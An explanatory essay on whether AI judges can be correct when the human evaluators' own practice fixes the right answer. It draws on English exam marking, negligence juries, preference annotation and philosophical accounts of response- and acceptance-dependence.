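# Automating judgment when the evaluators themselves make the answer correct

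## Which standards exist only in the practice of those who apply them?

An AI judge is an AI system that grades, ranks or decides cases under a standard. Some mark exam answers, and many more score the output of other AI systems. What makes a judgment correct varies with the standard. A proof checker, for example, is a program that tests a mathematical proof step by step. If one step does not follow from the steps before it, the proof fails, even if every living mathematician has accepted it. Examiners grading essays have no such independent test. An essay deserves a B at least partly because qualified examiners treat essays like it as B essays. If they all came to treat such work as a C, it would be hard to say what they had got wrong.

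A standard like the examiner's is evaluator-constituted, meaning that its correct application depends at least partly on how certain people (its evaluator community) judge, and not just on facts independent of them. Philosophers disagree about how judging could make an answer correct, but the practices are concrete enough to describe. Three good test cases are exam marking in England, the reasonable person in American negligence law, and the human preferences that companies use to train chatbots.

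### Three practices of judging

English pupils take GCSEs at about sixteen and A levels at about eighteen. Exam boards regulated by Ofqual set and mark both. The boards appoint assessors for their knowledge of a subject, train them, and give them a mark scheme, the written criteria for awarding marks on a question. (American teachers and AI researchers usually call this a "rubric".) Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance*, which covers A levels, says that many questions have no single right mark, and that two trained people judging reasonably will often give different ones. When a student asks for a review, the reviewer therefore changes the mark only to correct an error, such as an unmarked page, a misapplied mark scheme, or a judgment too harsh or lenient for a properly trained assessor. Ofqual reasons that replacing one defensible mark with another would be unfair to students who didn't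 ask for a review.

The boards still need a number to check their examiners against, so senior examiners mark a sample of answers in advance. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, describe how boards add these pre-marked answers, unidentified, to an examiner's queue, typically at a rate of about 5%. The senior examiners' mark counts as "definitive". An examiner whose marks differ too much from the definitive ones may receive guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. For long answers, some boards also have two examiners mark the same work blind. One method gives the student the higher mark, provided the two are close, which treats the examiners as equals. Another gives the student the senior examiner's mark.

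Rhead and colleagues used data from the summer 2017 exams to estimate a student's chance of receiving the definitive grade for a whole qualification. The estimates ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one in English language and literature. The lower figure is less alarming than it looks, because the measure counts every other legitimate mark as a miss, and the chance of receiving the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95 in every qualification.

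Negligence law relies on the judgment of people with no training. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care to prevent harm, and in California a jury decides what reasonable care was. The jury instruction, reprinted in Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, is only a few sentences long. It compares the defendant with "a reasonably careful person" in the same situation and leaves jurors to decide how such a person would have acted. The court states this standard, and the jury applies it whenever reasonable minds might differ about the conduct.

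The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5009. Predeliberation Instructions* (2025) requires each juror to decide personally, but only after considering the evidence with the others. Jurors may draw on common sense and experience but must not share information from special training, whereas exam boards tend to choose assessors for such training. Jurors may use the average of everyone's damages figures as a starting point for debate, but agreeing in advance to adopt it without further discussion invalidates the verdict.

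Deliberation does not have to end in consensus. In California civil trials, at least nine jurors must agree on each question, though not necessarily the same nine each time, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5017. Polling the Jury* (2025). Federal civil juries must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, as the Ninth Circuit's *3.1 Duty to Deliberate* explains. A ten-to-two split can therefore produce a verdict in a California court but not in a federal court that requires unanimity. If a jury deadlocks, the case may go to a second jury drawn from the same community, as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5013. Deadlocked Jury Admonition* (2025) warns, and no expert supplies the answer.

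Chatbot training relies on looser judgments. Annotators, often contractors, compare replies to the same request and pick the better one, and their choices shape what the chatbot learns to produce. They may have a rubric and some worked examples, but much still depends on how they interpret a word like "helpful". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that raters can reasonably disagree about a reply's helpfulness because of its length alone. The paper studies a closely related kind of judgment, the human ratings that developers use to check AI judges. Developers usually handle disagreement among these raters by collecting several ratings of each item and combining them into one "gold label". The raters need never confer, and the minority's view drops out of the label. The developers choose how to combine the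 ratings in advance and accept whatever results, which is roughly what a California jury may not do when setting damages.

### Rules, standards and mark schemes

Lawyers separate rules from standards. A rule sets out in advance what counts, so a police officer enforcing a speed limit of 65 miles an hour only has to read the speed. A standard names a quality, such as reasonable care, and whoever applies it has to work out what that quality requires in the case at hand. California drivers are subject to both. The common-law duty in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) applies to negligent driving that the state's Vehicle Code does not cover.

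*The Nature of Reasonableness*, by Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, summarises the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that legal systems deliberately leave standards like reasonableness open. On his account, such a standard passes the question from law to ordinary reasoning, so that everything relevant can count. Rules give clearer guidance, he thought, but sacrifice some justice.

Some scholars have tried to replace the openness with a calculation. On the Hand formula, a person who skips a precaution is careless when

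$$B < P \times L,$$

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of injury without it and L the size of the loss. If a $100 guard rail would prevent a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50,000 injury, the expected loss is $500, and leaving the rail out is negligent. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists all three quantities as primary factors but stops short of endorsing the formula. Standards also harden piecemeal: a statute or a court decision can settle what a reasonable person does in some particular situation, and the jury then has less left to decide.

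Mark schemes differ in how much judgment they leave to the examiner. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, gives the example of a question whose only correct answer is "oxygen". Checking an answer against that is nearly mechanical, but examiners had to use judgment earlier, when they wrote and refined the scheme, to decide which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol would do. For an extended essay, the scheme may instead describe several levels of performance. The examiner picks the description that fits best, then chooses a mark within that level's range, so much of the judging happens during marking.

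### How much depends on the judges

Almost no real standard is made entirely by the people who apply it. If a history essay dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067, the date is wrong, and a meeting of examiners could not make it right. Research by Suto and Greatorex, which Williamson cites, lists factual accuracy among the things an examiner may weigh when evaluating an answer, along with its structure, clarity and logic. So part of the mark depends on facts that examiners don't decide. But how many marks the essay should lose for the error, and whether a bold argument makes up for it, depend on how examiners weigh such things. Baird and Black, also cited by Williamson, go further and say that examiners assign scores based on their values, which come from their discipline and from educational culture. They add that the scores of these exams are not based on a developed theory of an underlying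 trait.

Helpfulness, similarly, depends only partly on what people want. Code in a chatbot's reply either runs or crashes, whatever the annotator thinks, but whether the explanation around it was too long depends much more on people's preferences.

Reasonableness is harder to classify, partly because it could depend on the practice of the people being judged or of the people judging them. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal court held tug owners at fault for not carrying working radio receivers, although the industry had no general custom of carrying them. The court accepted that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices. Custom among tug owners therefore could not set the standard. That leaves the practice of the people judging, and the same opinion held that courts must in the end say what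 the law requires.

Theorists disagree about how much this second practice settles, and Tobia and colleagues set out the main positions. If reasonable care is simply care that costs less than the harm it prevents, a unanimous jury can be wrong about it, just as a whole class can be wrong about a sum. If reasonable care depends on a community's own norms, a jury from that community has a much stronger claim to be right. Other writers base it on fair terms between free and equal people, not on what any community happens to believe. Calling reasonableness evaluator-constituted therefore partly takes a side in this dispute. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, within the range where reasonable minds differ, courts have no further fact to consult and accept what the jury finds.

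### AI judges, reliability and validity

Most current AI judges are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then follow written instructions. The user supplies the item to judge, some criteria, and sometimes a reference answer for comparison. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that score one item at a time, compare two, or rank a list. A judge may work alone, in a panel of several models, or alongside a person, and it can return an explanation or suggested improvements with its score. Developers use the results to measure AI systems, label data, and train other models.

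Exam marking adds some older designs, which differ in where human judgment enters. In the simplest, programmers write the examiners' decisions into fixed rules. Other systems learn from thousands of answers that people have already marked, and so pick up the examiners' habits, including the bad ones. A general-purpose language model can also work from the mark scheme alone, with no marked answers. That is cheap and flexible, but the model then has only as much of the examiners' practice as they managed to write down. Williamson also notes that such a model may give the same answer different marks on different occasions.

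That last defect is a lack of reliability. A measurement is reliable when repeating it gives the same result, whether the same judge repeats it or a second judge does. It is valid when it measures what it should. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide for people who use AI judges, says more carefully that one must be able to interpret the scores meaningfully in relation to a stated definition of the concept. An examiner who marked essays strictly by word count would be reliable, but the marks would not be a valid measure of essay quality.

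*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether seven AI judges ignore stylistic edits and respond to substantive ones, as a valid judge should. It made small edits of both kinds to texts, and human annotators established which way the judgment should move. At settings that held the judges' steadiness at 0.90 or higher, they scored 0.945 for steadiness and only 0.319 for responsiveness. They tended to notice when a claim had become broader but largely missed when it had become more strongly committed. Agreement among judges that respond so weakly to substantive changes is poor evidence that any of them is right.

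Reliability and validity are hard to separate, though, when the evaluators' own judgment makes an answer correct. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is reliable but invalid, and a better thermometer can reveal the error. If all examiners are two marks too generous, it is unclear what could play that role. Published criteria can reveal some such errors. If all the examiners were swayed by neat handwriting, we could tell they were wrong because neatness is not in the mark scheme. Where the written criteria don't settle the matter, the evidence for validity is largely more human judgment, as in the editing experiment, where the annotators supplied the right answers.

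### What to match, and who may change it

Suppose an exam board wants a machine to mark its history essays. The machine could aim to match the senior examiner's definitive mark, the mark most examiners would give, any mark in the range that Ofqual would let stand, or the mark scheme as written, even where examiners habitually depart from it. These targets can differ. Rhead and colleagues concede that when most examiners give a pre-marked answer something other than the definitive mark, the definitive mark may be the mistaken one. A machine built to reproduce definitive marks would repeat that mistake, and doing so would raise its measured accuracy.

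The practice also changes over time. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, a chapter of a torts textbook, says negligence law adapts to social and technological change because what counts as reasonable can change. A model trained on past judgments reflects the standards of the period those judgments came from. If its ratings and people's ratings start to differ some years later, the people may have changed their standard or become careless. The model may have changed instead, since companies update the underlying models, sometimes without announcing it.

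Only some people have the authority to change a standard. In California, an advisory committee reviews new cases and statutes and recommends changes to the jury instructions, which take effect once the Judicial Council of California approves them. Jurors then decide, one verdict at a time, what the words mean in practice. Exam marks also have official effect, and in England Ofqual does not accept AI as the sole means of deciding them, so people stay involved in every mark. Chatbot developers already use feedback from AI judges in training, so machine judgments help determine how later chatbots behave. The companies largely decide whose preferences those judgments should follow.

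## In what sense can evaluators make an answer correct?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love every pious action and no others, but disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love an action because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks it is pious because the gods love it. The same question arises when examiners agree that an essay deserves a B. They may have detected something that was true of the essay before anyone read it, or their agreement may be what makes it a B. We can't find out which by counting how often they agree, because we would expect good examiners to agree either way.

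The dispute is about the correctness condition for a mark, meaning what has to be true for the mark to be right. Calling a standard evaluator-constituted means only that this condition depends on the evaluators in some way. It could depend on what they did say, what they would say, or what their own practice gives them reason to say, and these can differ for the same essay.

### Detecting an answer or determining it

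The philosopher Crispin Wright turned the Euthyphro question into a test. It starts from a biconditional, a claim that two things are always true or false together:

$$x \text{ is } F \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{a suitable judge in suitable conditions would judge } x \text{ to be } F.$$

Socrates and Euthyphro could both accept this biconditional with "pious" for F and the gods as judges. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that they disagree about the "order of determination", or which side of the biconditional holds because of the other. The concept is judgment-dependent if something is F because suitable judges would judge it so, but not if the judges are merely good at spotting what is F.

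Wright allows Euthyphro's reading only if four conditions hold. Anyone who understands the concept must be able to know, without investigating, that the biconditional is true. The description of the suitable judge and conditions must not presuppose any facts about which things are F. No other explanation may account equally well for the match between judgments and facts. Finally, the description must be substantial, so it can't amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right". Otherwise every concept would pass. For example, people who have whatever it takes to judge shapes correctly will do so, but that is no reason to think shapes depend on people.

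In Wright's view, colours pass this test because we can describe good conditions for seeing them (a steady object in full view and good light, an attentive observer with normal eyesight) without mentioning what colour anything is. Shapes fail because an observer has to look at an object from several sides, so we must assume that it keeps its shape in the meantime, which presupposes facts about its shape. Several observers looking at once might avoid this problem, but measurements with a ruler and protractor would still override their judgments, and we know only from experience that careful observation and careful measurement agree.

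We have no independent measure of how good an argument must be to earn a B, so in that respect grades look more like colours. The demand for a substantial description is harder to meet. Wright found the same difficulty with moral judgments, such as whether a remark of Jones's was "culpably insensitive". A suitable judge would need the right moral principles, and which principles are right is itself a moral question. He concluded that moral qualities are not judgment-dependent in the way colours are.

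An exam board that defined a suitable examiner as someone with sound historical judgment would make the same mistake. It could instead require examiners to have a history degree, complete the training, and see the whole script and the mark scheme. The board can check all of this without knowing the right mark. But examiners who meet these requirements could still be wrong, since the training might teach them a bad habit. Ofqual's phrase "properly trained" could mean either that examiners have learned to judge soundly or that they have completed the training.

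Bringing about good conditions can also change what we are judging. Wright's example is a chameleon sitting on green cloth in the dark. We need light to see its colour, but turning on the light may make it change colour. He therefore weakened the biconditional, so that it holds only when conditions are already suitable:

$$\text{conditions are suitable} \;\rightarrow\; (x \text{ is } F \leftrightarrow \text{a suitable judge would judge } x \text{ to be } F).$$

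The drawback is that this version leaves open what is true of the chameleon in the dark. Reading an essay doesn't change the essay, but it might change the examiners. A panel that spends a day discussing what makes a B may end the day with a different idea of a B.

Another objection comes from Mark Johnston, who coined the term "response-dependence" for the wider family of concepts tied to human responses. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) set out his argument with an example. John believes an apple is red, and a good explanation is that it is red. If the meaning of "red" makes being red equivalent to being what attentive people would believe is red, we should be able to swap one for the other in that explanation. But then we would be saying that John believes the apple is red because he is attentive and believes it is red, which explains nothing.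 The argument depends on whether we may make such swaps inside explanations. Even if we may, it seems less damaging for grades than for colours. An examiner who gave an essay a B would normally defend the mark by pointing to the essay's argument and evidence, and "because it was a B" would add little.

### What judges would say and what they did say

On Wright's account, a thing can be red even if nobody ever sees it, because its being red depends on how a judge would respond. Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, argues that many social concepts, by contrast, apply only if people have actually responded in some way. He is arguing against Richard Holton and Johnston, who had analysed social concepts in terms of hypothetical responses.

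Holton suggested that a thing is popular exactly when the majority judge that they like it. Hindriks requires only that many people like the thing, and he adds that popularity varies from group to group. But his main point is that Holton's definition depends on what people actually think, so a song that everyone would love but nobody has heard isn't popular. Holton also imagined a game in which a team has whatever score the referee judges it to have. Hindriks replies that the referee's call matters more than her judgment. If someone bribes her and she calls a goal she doesn't believe was scored, the score still changes.

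Johnston's example was the constitutionality of American laws. On his analysis, a law is constitutional if the Supreme Court is not disposed ultimately to regard it as unconstitutional. Hindriks objects that in clear cases, constitutionality depends on whether the law conflicts with the constitution, and the Court's dispositions ought to follow that. In unclear cases, he thinks the Court's actual ruling settles the question. One could reply that a ruling made in good conditions shows how the Court was already disposed to rule. Hindriks answers that a disposition, together with the conditions, would allow only one response, whereas the Court can choose within limits, so there may be no fact about how it would rule until it does.

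When more than one mark would be acceptable, an examiner's choice may often settle which one a student gets. Suppose Ofqual would let either 17 or 18 stand for an essay. There may be no fact about which mark a suitable examiner would give until an examiner chooses. The chosen mark then becomes the student's mark, even though it wasn't the only right one beforehand.

Hindriks calls concepts acceptance-dependent when they apply because a group accepts that they do:

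$$x \text{ is } F \text{ in context } C \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{group } G \text{ in } C \text{ accepts } x \text{ as } F.$$

Shells are money in a society whose members accept them as money, and stop being money when enough members stop accepting them. A group can also let an authority decide, such as a central bank or a referee, so that x is F if the authority declares it to be. Or the group can accept a rule, so that x is F if x meets the rule. "Popular" fits none of these cases, because a song's popularity depends on what people like, and nobody can make a song popular by declaring it so. Similarly, a company doesn't seem able to make its chatbot's replies helpful by declaring them helpful, whereas an exam board does make a mark the student's mark by declaring it.

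Some words, such as Hindriks's example "murderer", have both an official and an ordinary sense. In the legal sense, a person becomes a murderer when a court convicts them, but in the ordinary sense, being a murderer depends on whether they killed someone, whatever the court found. "A B essay" seems to have the same two senses. The board's verdict settles which grade the essay got, but it may not settle which grade the essay deserved.

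The two kinds of dependence also differ in when a whole community can be mistaken. If a concept is judgment-dependent, everyone may be mistaken when conditions are poor, as when a whole crowd misjudges a colour under a street lamp. Hindriks thinks that if a concept is acceptance-dependent, a whole community cannot be mistaken, provided its members are right about one another's attitudes. One person can wrongly believe that shells are money here, but the people who use them can't all be wrong about it. That seems right for money, but less so for a rule that a group accepts, because the whole group could still misapply the rule if it can require something that none of them has noticed.

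### A final verdict can still be wrong

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought a rule could make an evaluator's answer correct, and used a game to explain why. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines players who keep score themselves, applying the scoring rule as honestly as they can. They then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. From then on, the score is in one sense whatever the scorer says it is, so a run she records counts even if the batsman never moved.

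But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and her duty is to apply it. Hart describes a different game, "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Nobody could criticise a ruling in that game as mistaken, because the scorer would have nothing to get right or wrong. In cricket her rulings are final, but they can be wrong. An appeal can correct some of her mistakes, but appeals have to end with someone who can also make mistakes.

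The difference shows in what the players are doing when they call out the score. In scorer's discretion they could only be predicting what the scorer will say. In cricket they are applying the scoring rule, just as she is, though without official effect. If she disagrees with them, the result ignores their view, but they haven't made a failed prediction. (The same distinction matters for a machine that learns to predict verdicts.)

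Hart also explains how one game could turn into the other. A game is still cricket if some rulings are plainly wrong. But if such rulings become frequent, or the scorer rejects the scoring rule altogether, and the players accept this, they are no longer playing cricket. So the standard depends, in one sense, on the people who apply it. Hart accepts that judicial standards could not exist unless most judges of the time followed them and criticised departures from them. But he denies that this means any judge creates the standards, because they are already in place when each judge takes office, and a judge can change them only in limited ways.

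All this depends on the rule having a core of settled meaning. Outside that core, in what Hart calls the rule's area of "open texture", the scorer has to choose, and it is much less clear whether she can be wrong. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses three senses of "discretion" that Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, distinguished. An official may have discretion because she has to use judgment, because nobody can overturn her decision, or because no standard binds her. A sergeant ordered to pick the five most experienced soldiers has to use judgment. One who may pick any five has discretion in the third, strong sense, because the order sets no standard for the choice.

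Dworkin thought theories like Hart's left judges with strong discretion in hard cases. Shiner disagrees, because a judge with no settled rule must still reason from earlier decisions, which narrow the choice without dictating it. He blames Hart for inviting the misreading by talking of "gaps" in the law. Shiner's description also fits an examiner choosing between a mark of 17 and one of 18. She can't get the answer from the mark scheme alone, but she shouldn't choose at random.

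### Can everyone be wrong?

Hart's reply to the sceptic assumes that a rule can settle cases nobody has yet considered. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein that this is much harder to explain than it looks. Miller explains the argument clearly in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*.

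Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. He now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" Jones has always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If so, he should have answered 5. The suggestion is mad, but it is hard to find a fact about Jones that makes it false. All his past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. His dispositions don't rule out such alternatives either. Some numbers are so large that he would die before taking them in, and a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything he is disposed to do.

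Supposing that Jones lived long enough and had a big enough brain doesn't guarantee that he would give the sum, because if he meant some other function, those improvements would help him give some other answer. To guarantee the sum, we would have to add that he means addition, which is what we were trying to explain.

Examiners face a more ordinary version of this problem when they mark an essay unlike any they have seen. They have applied the phrase "well-supported argument" to thousands of essays, but their past marks are consistent with more than one way of applying it to the new one. Adding a note to the mark scheme helps, but the same problem arises when someone has to interpret the note.

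In his "sceptical solution", Kripke describes when people are entitled to say what someone means, rather than looking for a fact about that person that determines it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, members of a speech community may say that a person means green by "green" once they have seen her use of the word agree with theirs in enough cases. On this view, it makes sense to call an individual's answer wrong only because it can disagree with other people's answers. Wright (1984), who doubts that Kripke interprets Wittgenstein correctly, notes that Kripke does not apply this account to the community as a whole.

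Many critics object that if an individual needs other people before his answers can be right or wrong, it is unclear whom the community needs. Treating agreement as correctness also seems to make it impossible for everyone to be wrong at once. But if a fault in the scanner made "1066" look like "1068" on every examiner's screen, they would all agree in marking a correct answer wrong. Colin McGinn added that agreement isn't what we care about. I would treat Jones's agreement with my sums as a sign that he means addition only if I had been adding reliably, and if I were drunk, I would want him to disagree.

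One reply is that Kripke described only when people are willing to say that someone means addition. He did not define the right answer as the popular one or change the rules of arithmetic, so a whole community could still get a sum wrong. This avoids the absurd result, but it also gives up the claim that agreement makes answers correct, which a defender of evaluator-constituted standards may have hoped to take from Kripke.

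Wright's *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980) presents a stronger view, that the community as a whole has no standard to meet. This view replaces the ordinary idea of truth with a thinner one, and Wright's later writings suggest he gave it up. The view is very hard to believe about addition, and easier to believe about how much a bold thesis should count in a history essay. Even for essays, though, it is awkward for anyone who thinks examiners sometimes learn to mark better.

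Alternatively, one could count only the responses that people give in good conditions, which would exclude the agreement among the examiners with the faulty scanner. Kripke's objection to ideal conditions could undermine this reply if the aim is to explain all meaning from scratch. But a theory of exam grades can assume that examiners understand English and know what an argument is, as long as it doesn't also assume which mark is right.

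Still others refuse to explain meaning in other terms, and say that meaning addition by "plus" is a fact of its own kind. Miller lists this among the answers that Kripke's sceptic considers and rejects. Examiners can mark essays without settling this dispute. If the sceptic is right, nobody means anything by "plus" either, so the problem is no worse for marking essays than for arithmetic. However, the argument does show that a community's past judgments alone do not determine what its standard requires next.

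### Which judges, and when?

The phrase "what judges would say" doesn't specify which judges. It could mean judges as they are now, even when we ask about another time, or judges as they are at the time in question. Philosophers call the first reading rigid, because it holds the judges fixed.

If being green depended on how things look to people at the time, then a change in everyone's brains that made grass look red would stop grass being green. Many philosophers find that absurd. Like Wright, they tie colour to people as they actually are, so grass would still be green after the change and people would see it wrongly. The same worry is more serious in ethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn argued that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, this would only mean that everyone had got worse, and maltreating animals would still not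 be permissible.

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, uses the example of wrongness to examine how the rigid reading affects the claim that a standard depends on us. On a simple non-rigid account, an action is wrong if the agent's own society would disapprove of it at the time. Wrongness then really does depend on people's responses, whatever they are, so torture for fun would be permissible in a society that approved of it. Asking instead what those people would think if they were better informed or kinder reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

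A rigid account uses the same responders for every action. They might be the speaker's own society as it is now, or an imaginary observer who is perfectly rational and benevolent. If those responders would disapprove of torture, torture is wrong everywhere, and a society that approves of it is depraved.

Vallentyne argues that rigid accounts achieve this only by giving up the dependence of wrongness on people's responses. The responders must be reacting to something about the actions, or their disapproval would be random. Once we fix who they are and the conditions they are in, we also fix which features they disapprove of, perhaps a long list. An action is then wrong, in every possible situation, exactly when it has at least one of those features. Vallentyne concludes that wrongness just is having such a feature, and that the responses only helped us to pick it out. He compares this to picking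 out water as the clear stuff in our rivers. What we pick out is H₂O, and water would still be H₂O if the rivers ran with something else. Rigid accounts are therefore a form of objectivism, even though they mention people's responses.

The conclusion depends on when two properties count as the same. Vallentyne counts them as the same if nothing could have one without the other, and acknowledges that the conclusion wouldn't follow on some other conceptions of a property. He also notes that David Lewis described his own rigid account as subjectivist. But Vallentyne's argument shows that rigid accounts give up something people often want from a response-based theory: a standard that would change if the responses did.

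For grades the choice is practical. Suppose examiners in 2017 reward long introductions and examiners in 2040 penalise them, so the same essay would earn a B in 2017 and a C in 2040. If the 2017 examiners set the standard for every year, it is a B essay whenever someone writes it, and the 2040 examiners are marking it too harshly. If each year's examiners set the standard for that year, it is a B essay in 2017 and a C essay in 2040, and both groups are right. A third possibility is that each group uses "B" rigidly, so that the grade depends on that group's own responses whatever year the essay is written. Vallentyne points out that words then work a little like "now", which refers to a different time whenever someone uses it. The two groups would seem to disagree about the essay, but their claims could both be true.

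Whether to hold the evaluators fixed or let them vary seems to depend on the practice. An employer comparing a B grade from 2017 with one from 2040 wants them to mean the same thing, which favours holding the examiners fixed. In negligence law, there is reason to let the judges vary, because people ought to take the precautions that are reasonable in their own time.

### Four accounts of a correct mark

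Suppose a student's history essay is marked out of 25. There are at least four ways to define the correct mark, and they can give four different results.

- On the actual-verdict account, the correct mark is the one the essay officially received. The examiner overlooked the last page and gave it 14, and nobody asked for a review. The mark is therefore 14, and there is nothing further to be right about.
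- On the community account, it is the mark that trained examiners would give in ordinary good conditions. Reading the whole essay, they would give it 17.
- On the ideal-reflection account, it is the mark those examiners would give with full information, plenty of time and a chance to hear objections. They would realise that they had been marking the essay down for stating its conclusion first, which they see no good reason to do, and would give it 19.
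- On the practice-norms account, it is the mark that the practice's own norms and reasons support, even if none of these examiners would ever give it. The essay uses a source in an unfamiliar way that they would fail to appreciate however long they talked. It meets what the mark scheme asks for under use of evidence, and deserves 21.

The actual-verdict account is hard to accept as a general account of what essays deserve. It turns marking into scorer's discretion, so a student could not complain that the examiner had missed a page. It works much better as an account of which mark counts, and people who say that a jury's finding "is" the answer may mean only that the finding is the one that counts.

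The community account allows for individual mistakes and for mistakes that everyone makes in poor conditions, but a prejudice that trained examiners share and bring to every script wouldn't count as a mistake. Anyone who uses the account also has to decide whether to hold the examiners fixed and, when examiners disagree, how large a majority counts as what "the community" would say.

Ideal reflection can correct a shared prejudice, but only if we define "ideal" without referring to the right answer. Defining it as reflecting until one reaches the right mark just repeats "whatever it takes", while a specific procedure, such as a week of discussion with all the scripts available, will leave some prejudices in place. Vallentyne also notes, crediting Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, that the more we idealise the judges, the less they resemble us and the less clear it is why their reactions should matter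 to us.

The practice-norms account leaves the most room for evaluators to be wrong. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* describes a related objection to Hart. On one interpretation, he either identified rules with social practices or derived them from such practices, and his critics objected that our duties can go beyond our practices. Dworkin thought that judges should look for the principles that best fit and justify the settled law, which could show that a long line of judges had been wrong. An examiner could similarly argue from the purposes of a history exam for a mark that her colleagues would reject.

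It is hard to say what makes her right if her colleagues remain unconvinced. She can appeal to the wording of the mark scheme, to the marks they have given comparable essays, and to what they say they value. Sometimes this evidence will support one mark over all others. Often it will rule out 14 and 25 but leave several marks in between. This account then doesn't pick out one correct mark, and the essay deserves any mark in that range.

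## What would make an AI judge correct?

An exam board can't say how often a marking machine is right until it has said what would make a mark right. In an invented example, an essay is marked out of 20. Of 100 qualified markers, 55 would give it 14, 30 would give it 13 and 15 would give it 16. The official mark is 13, because that is what the examiner who happened to receive the essay gave it. If all 100 markers could discuss the essay for as long as they liked, most would settle on 15.

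### Four conditions for one essay

On the actual-verdict account, the machine is correct if it gives 13, the mark actually awarded. But an examiner's mark may depend partly on how strict she is and how tired she was, so a machine could raise its accuracy by using her name and the time of day, even though this would make it a worse marker. And if the board makes the machine's own mark the official one, any mark the machine gives is correct by definition.

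On the community account, the machine should give 14, which is the most common mark and also the median and the mean. These three can differ. If the 15 generous markers would give 20 instead of 16, the mean would rise to 14.6 but the most common mark would still be 14. So someone has to decide how to combine the markers' views. Once that is decided, the condition is fairly easy to test, because the board can ask a sample of markers to mark a sample of essays.

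On the ideal-reflection account, the correct mark is 15, which none of the 100 markers would give on their own. A machine that gave 15 would disagree with all of them, and training it on their individual marks would teach it not to give 15. The board would have to hold the discussion for at least some essays to find out that 15 was correct. It would also have to decide in advance who takes part and how long the discussion lasts.

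On the practice-norms account, the machine's mark has to fall within the range that the mark scheme and the practice's other reasons support to be correct. If the markers who would give 13 have overlooked a point that the mark scheme credits, 13 is too low and the range might be 14 to 16. But if they noticed everything and gave the essay's ambition less weight, as the mark scheme allows, 13 might be in the range too, which would make 13, 14 and 15 all correct.

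A machine that gave this essay 14 on Monday and 15 on Tuesday would meet the practice-norms condition both times. But giving two students different marks for the same essay would be unfair, so a board would want consistency as well as correctness.

### When a prediction is not a verdict

Suppose a machine always predicts the mark that the official examiner later gives. The exam board may still need the examiner, depending on how her response is supposed to make the mark correct.

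If an essay's mark depends on the examiner's actual response, the board still needs her. Until she marks the essay, it has no mark, and the machine's output is only a correct prediction of what she will do, just as a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office. If the board sends her home, there may be no fact about which mark she would have chosen, as with the Supreme Court on Hindriks's account, and so nothing to make the prediction true.

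He distinguishes practical authority from merely epistemic authority. Someone with epistemic authority is good at finding out whether a thing is so, while someone with practical authority can make it so by deciding. An accurate predictor has at most the epistemic kind. It could gain practical authority if enough people accepted its outputs as settling the matter, as players accept a referee's calls, but its accuracy would not be what made those outputs official. A board that drew lots to choose between 13 and 14 would produce official marks too, if people accepted the procedure. (Whether regulators and courts would accept a machine's verdict is a separate question.)

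Williamson gives another reason to distinguish a machine's output from an examiner's mark. In a working paper for Ofqual, she contrasts judgment, which involves deliberation, with "reckoning", which is more like calculation. She describes academic judgment as thinking about another person's thinking, and argues that no current AI does this. If examiners and students accept only the results of academic judgment as marks, a machine's number isn't yet a mark, even when it matches the examiner's.

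If the correct mark instead depends on what suitable markers would say, none of them has to read the essay. A machine that reliably predicts what they would say will give the correct mark. Similarly, even if colour depends on how things look to people, an instrument can match paint to a curtain without anyone looking at every tin. Someone still has to award the mark, but prediction may be enough to establish which mark the essay deserves.

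An AI judge would have to predict how markers respond in good conditions, but past marks include some that people gave in a hurry. It would also have to be right about unfamiliar essays, and a good score on old ones doesn't guarantee that. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that judges blind to the quality they were supposed to measure still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

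### Predict, complement, replicate or improve

Williamson's working paper lists four possible aims for an automated marker, taken from a different Williamson's 2013 work on automated essay scoring. The marker may predict the mark a person would have given. It may complement human markers by measuring some aspects of writing better than they do and others less well. It may replicate human marking, including its flaws, or improve on it by keeping the good features and removing the bad ones.

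In the example, prediction and replication require different marks. To match a randomly chosen marker as often as possible, a machine should give the essay 14 every time. To replicate the markers' behaviour in full, it should give 14 on 55 runs out of 100, 13 on 30 and 16 on 15. Few people would want a machine that varied its marks at random to mimic the markers, and according to Williamson, developers don't usually cite replication as a goal.

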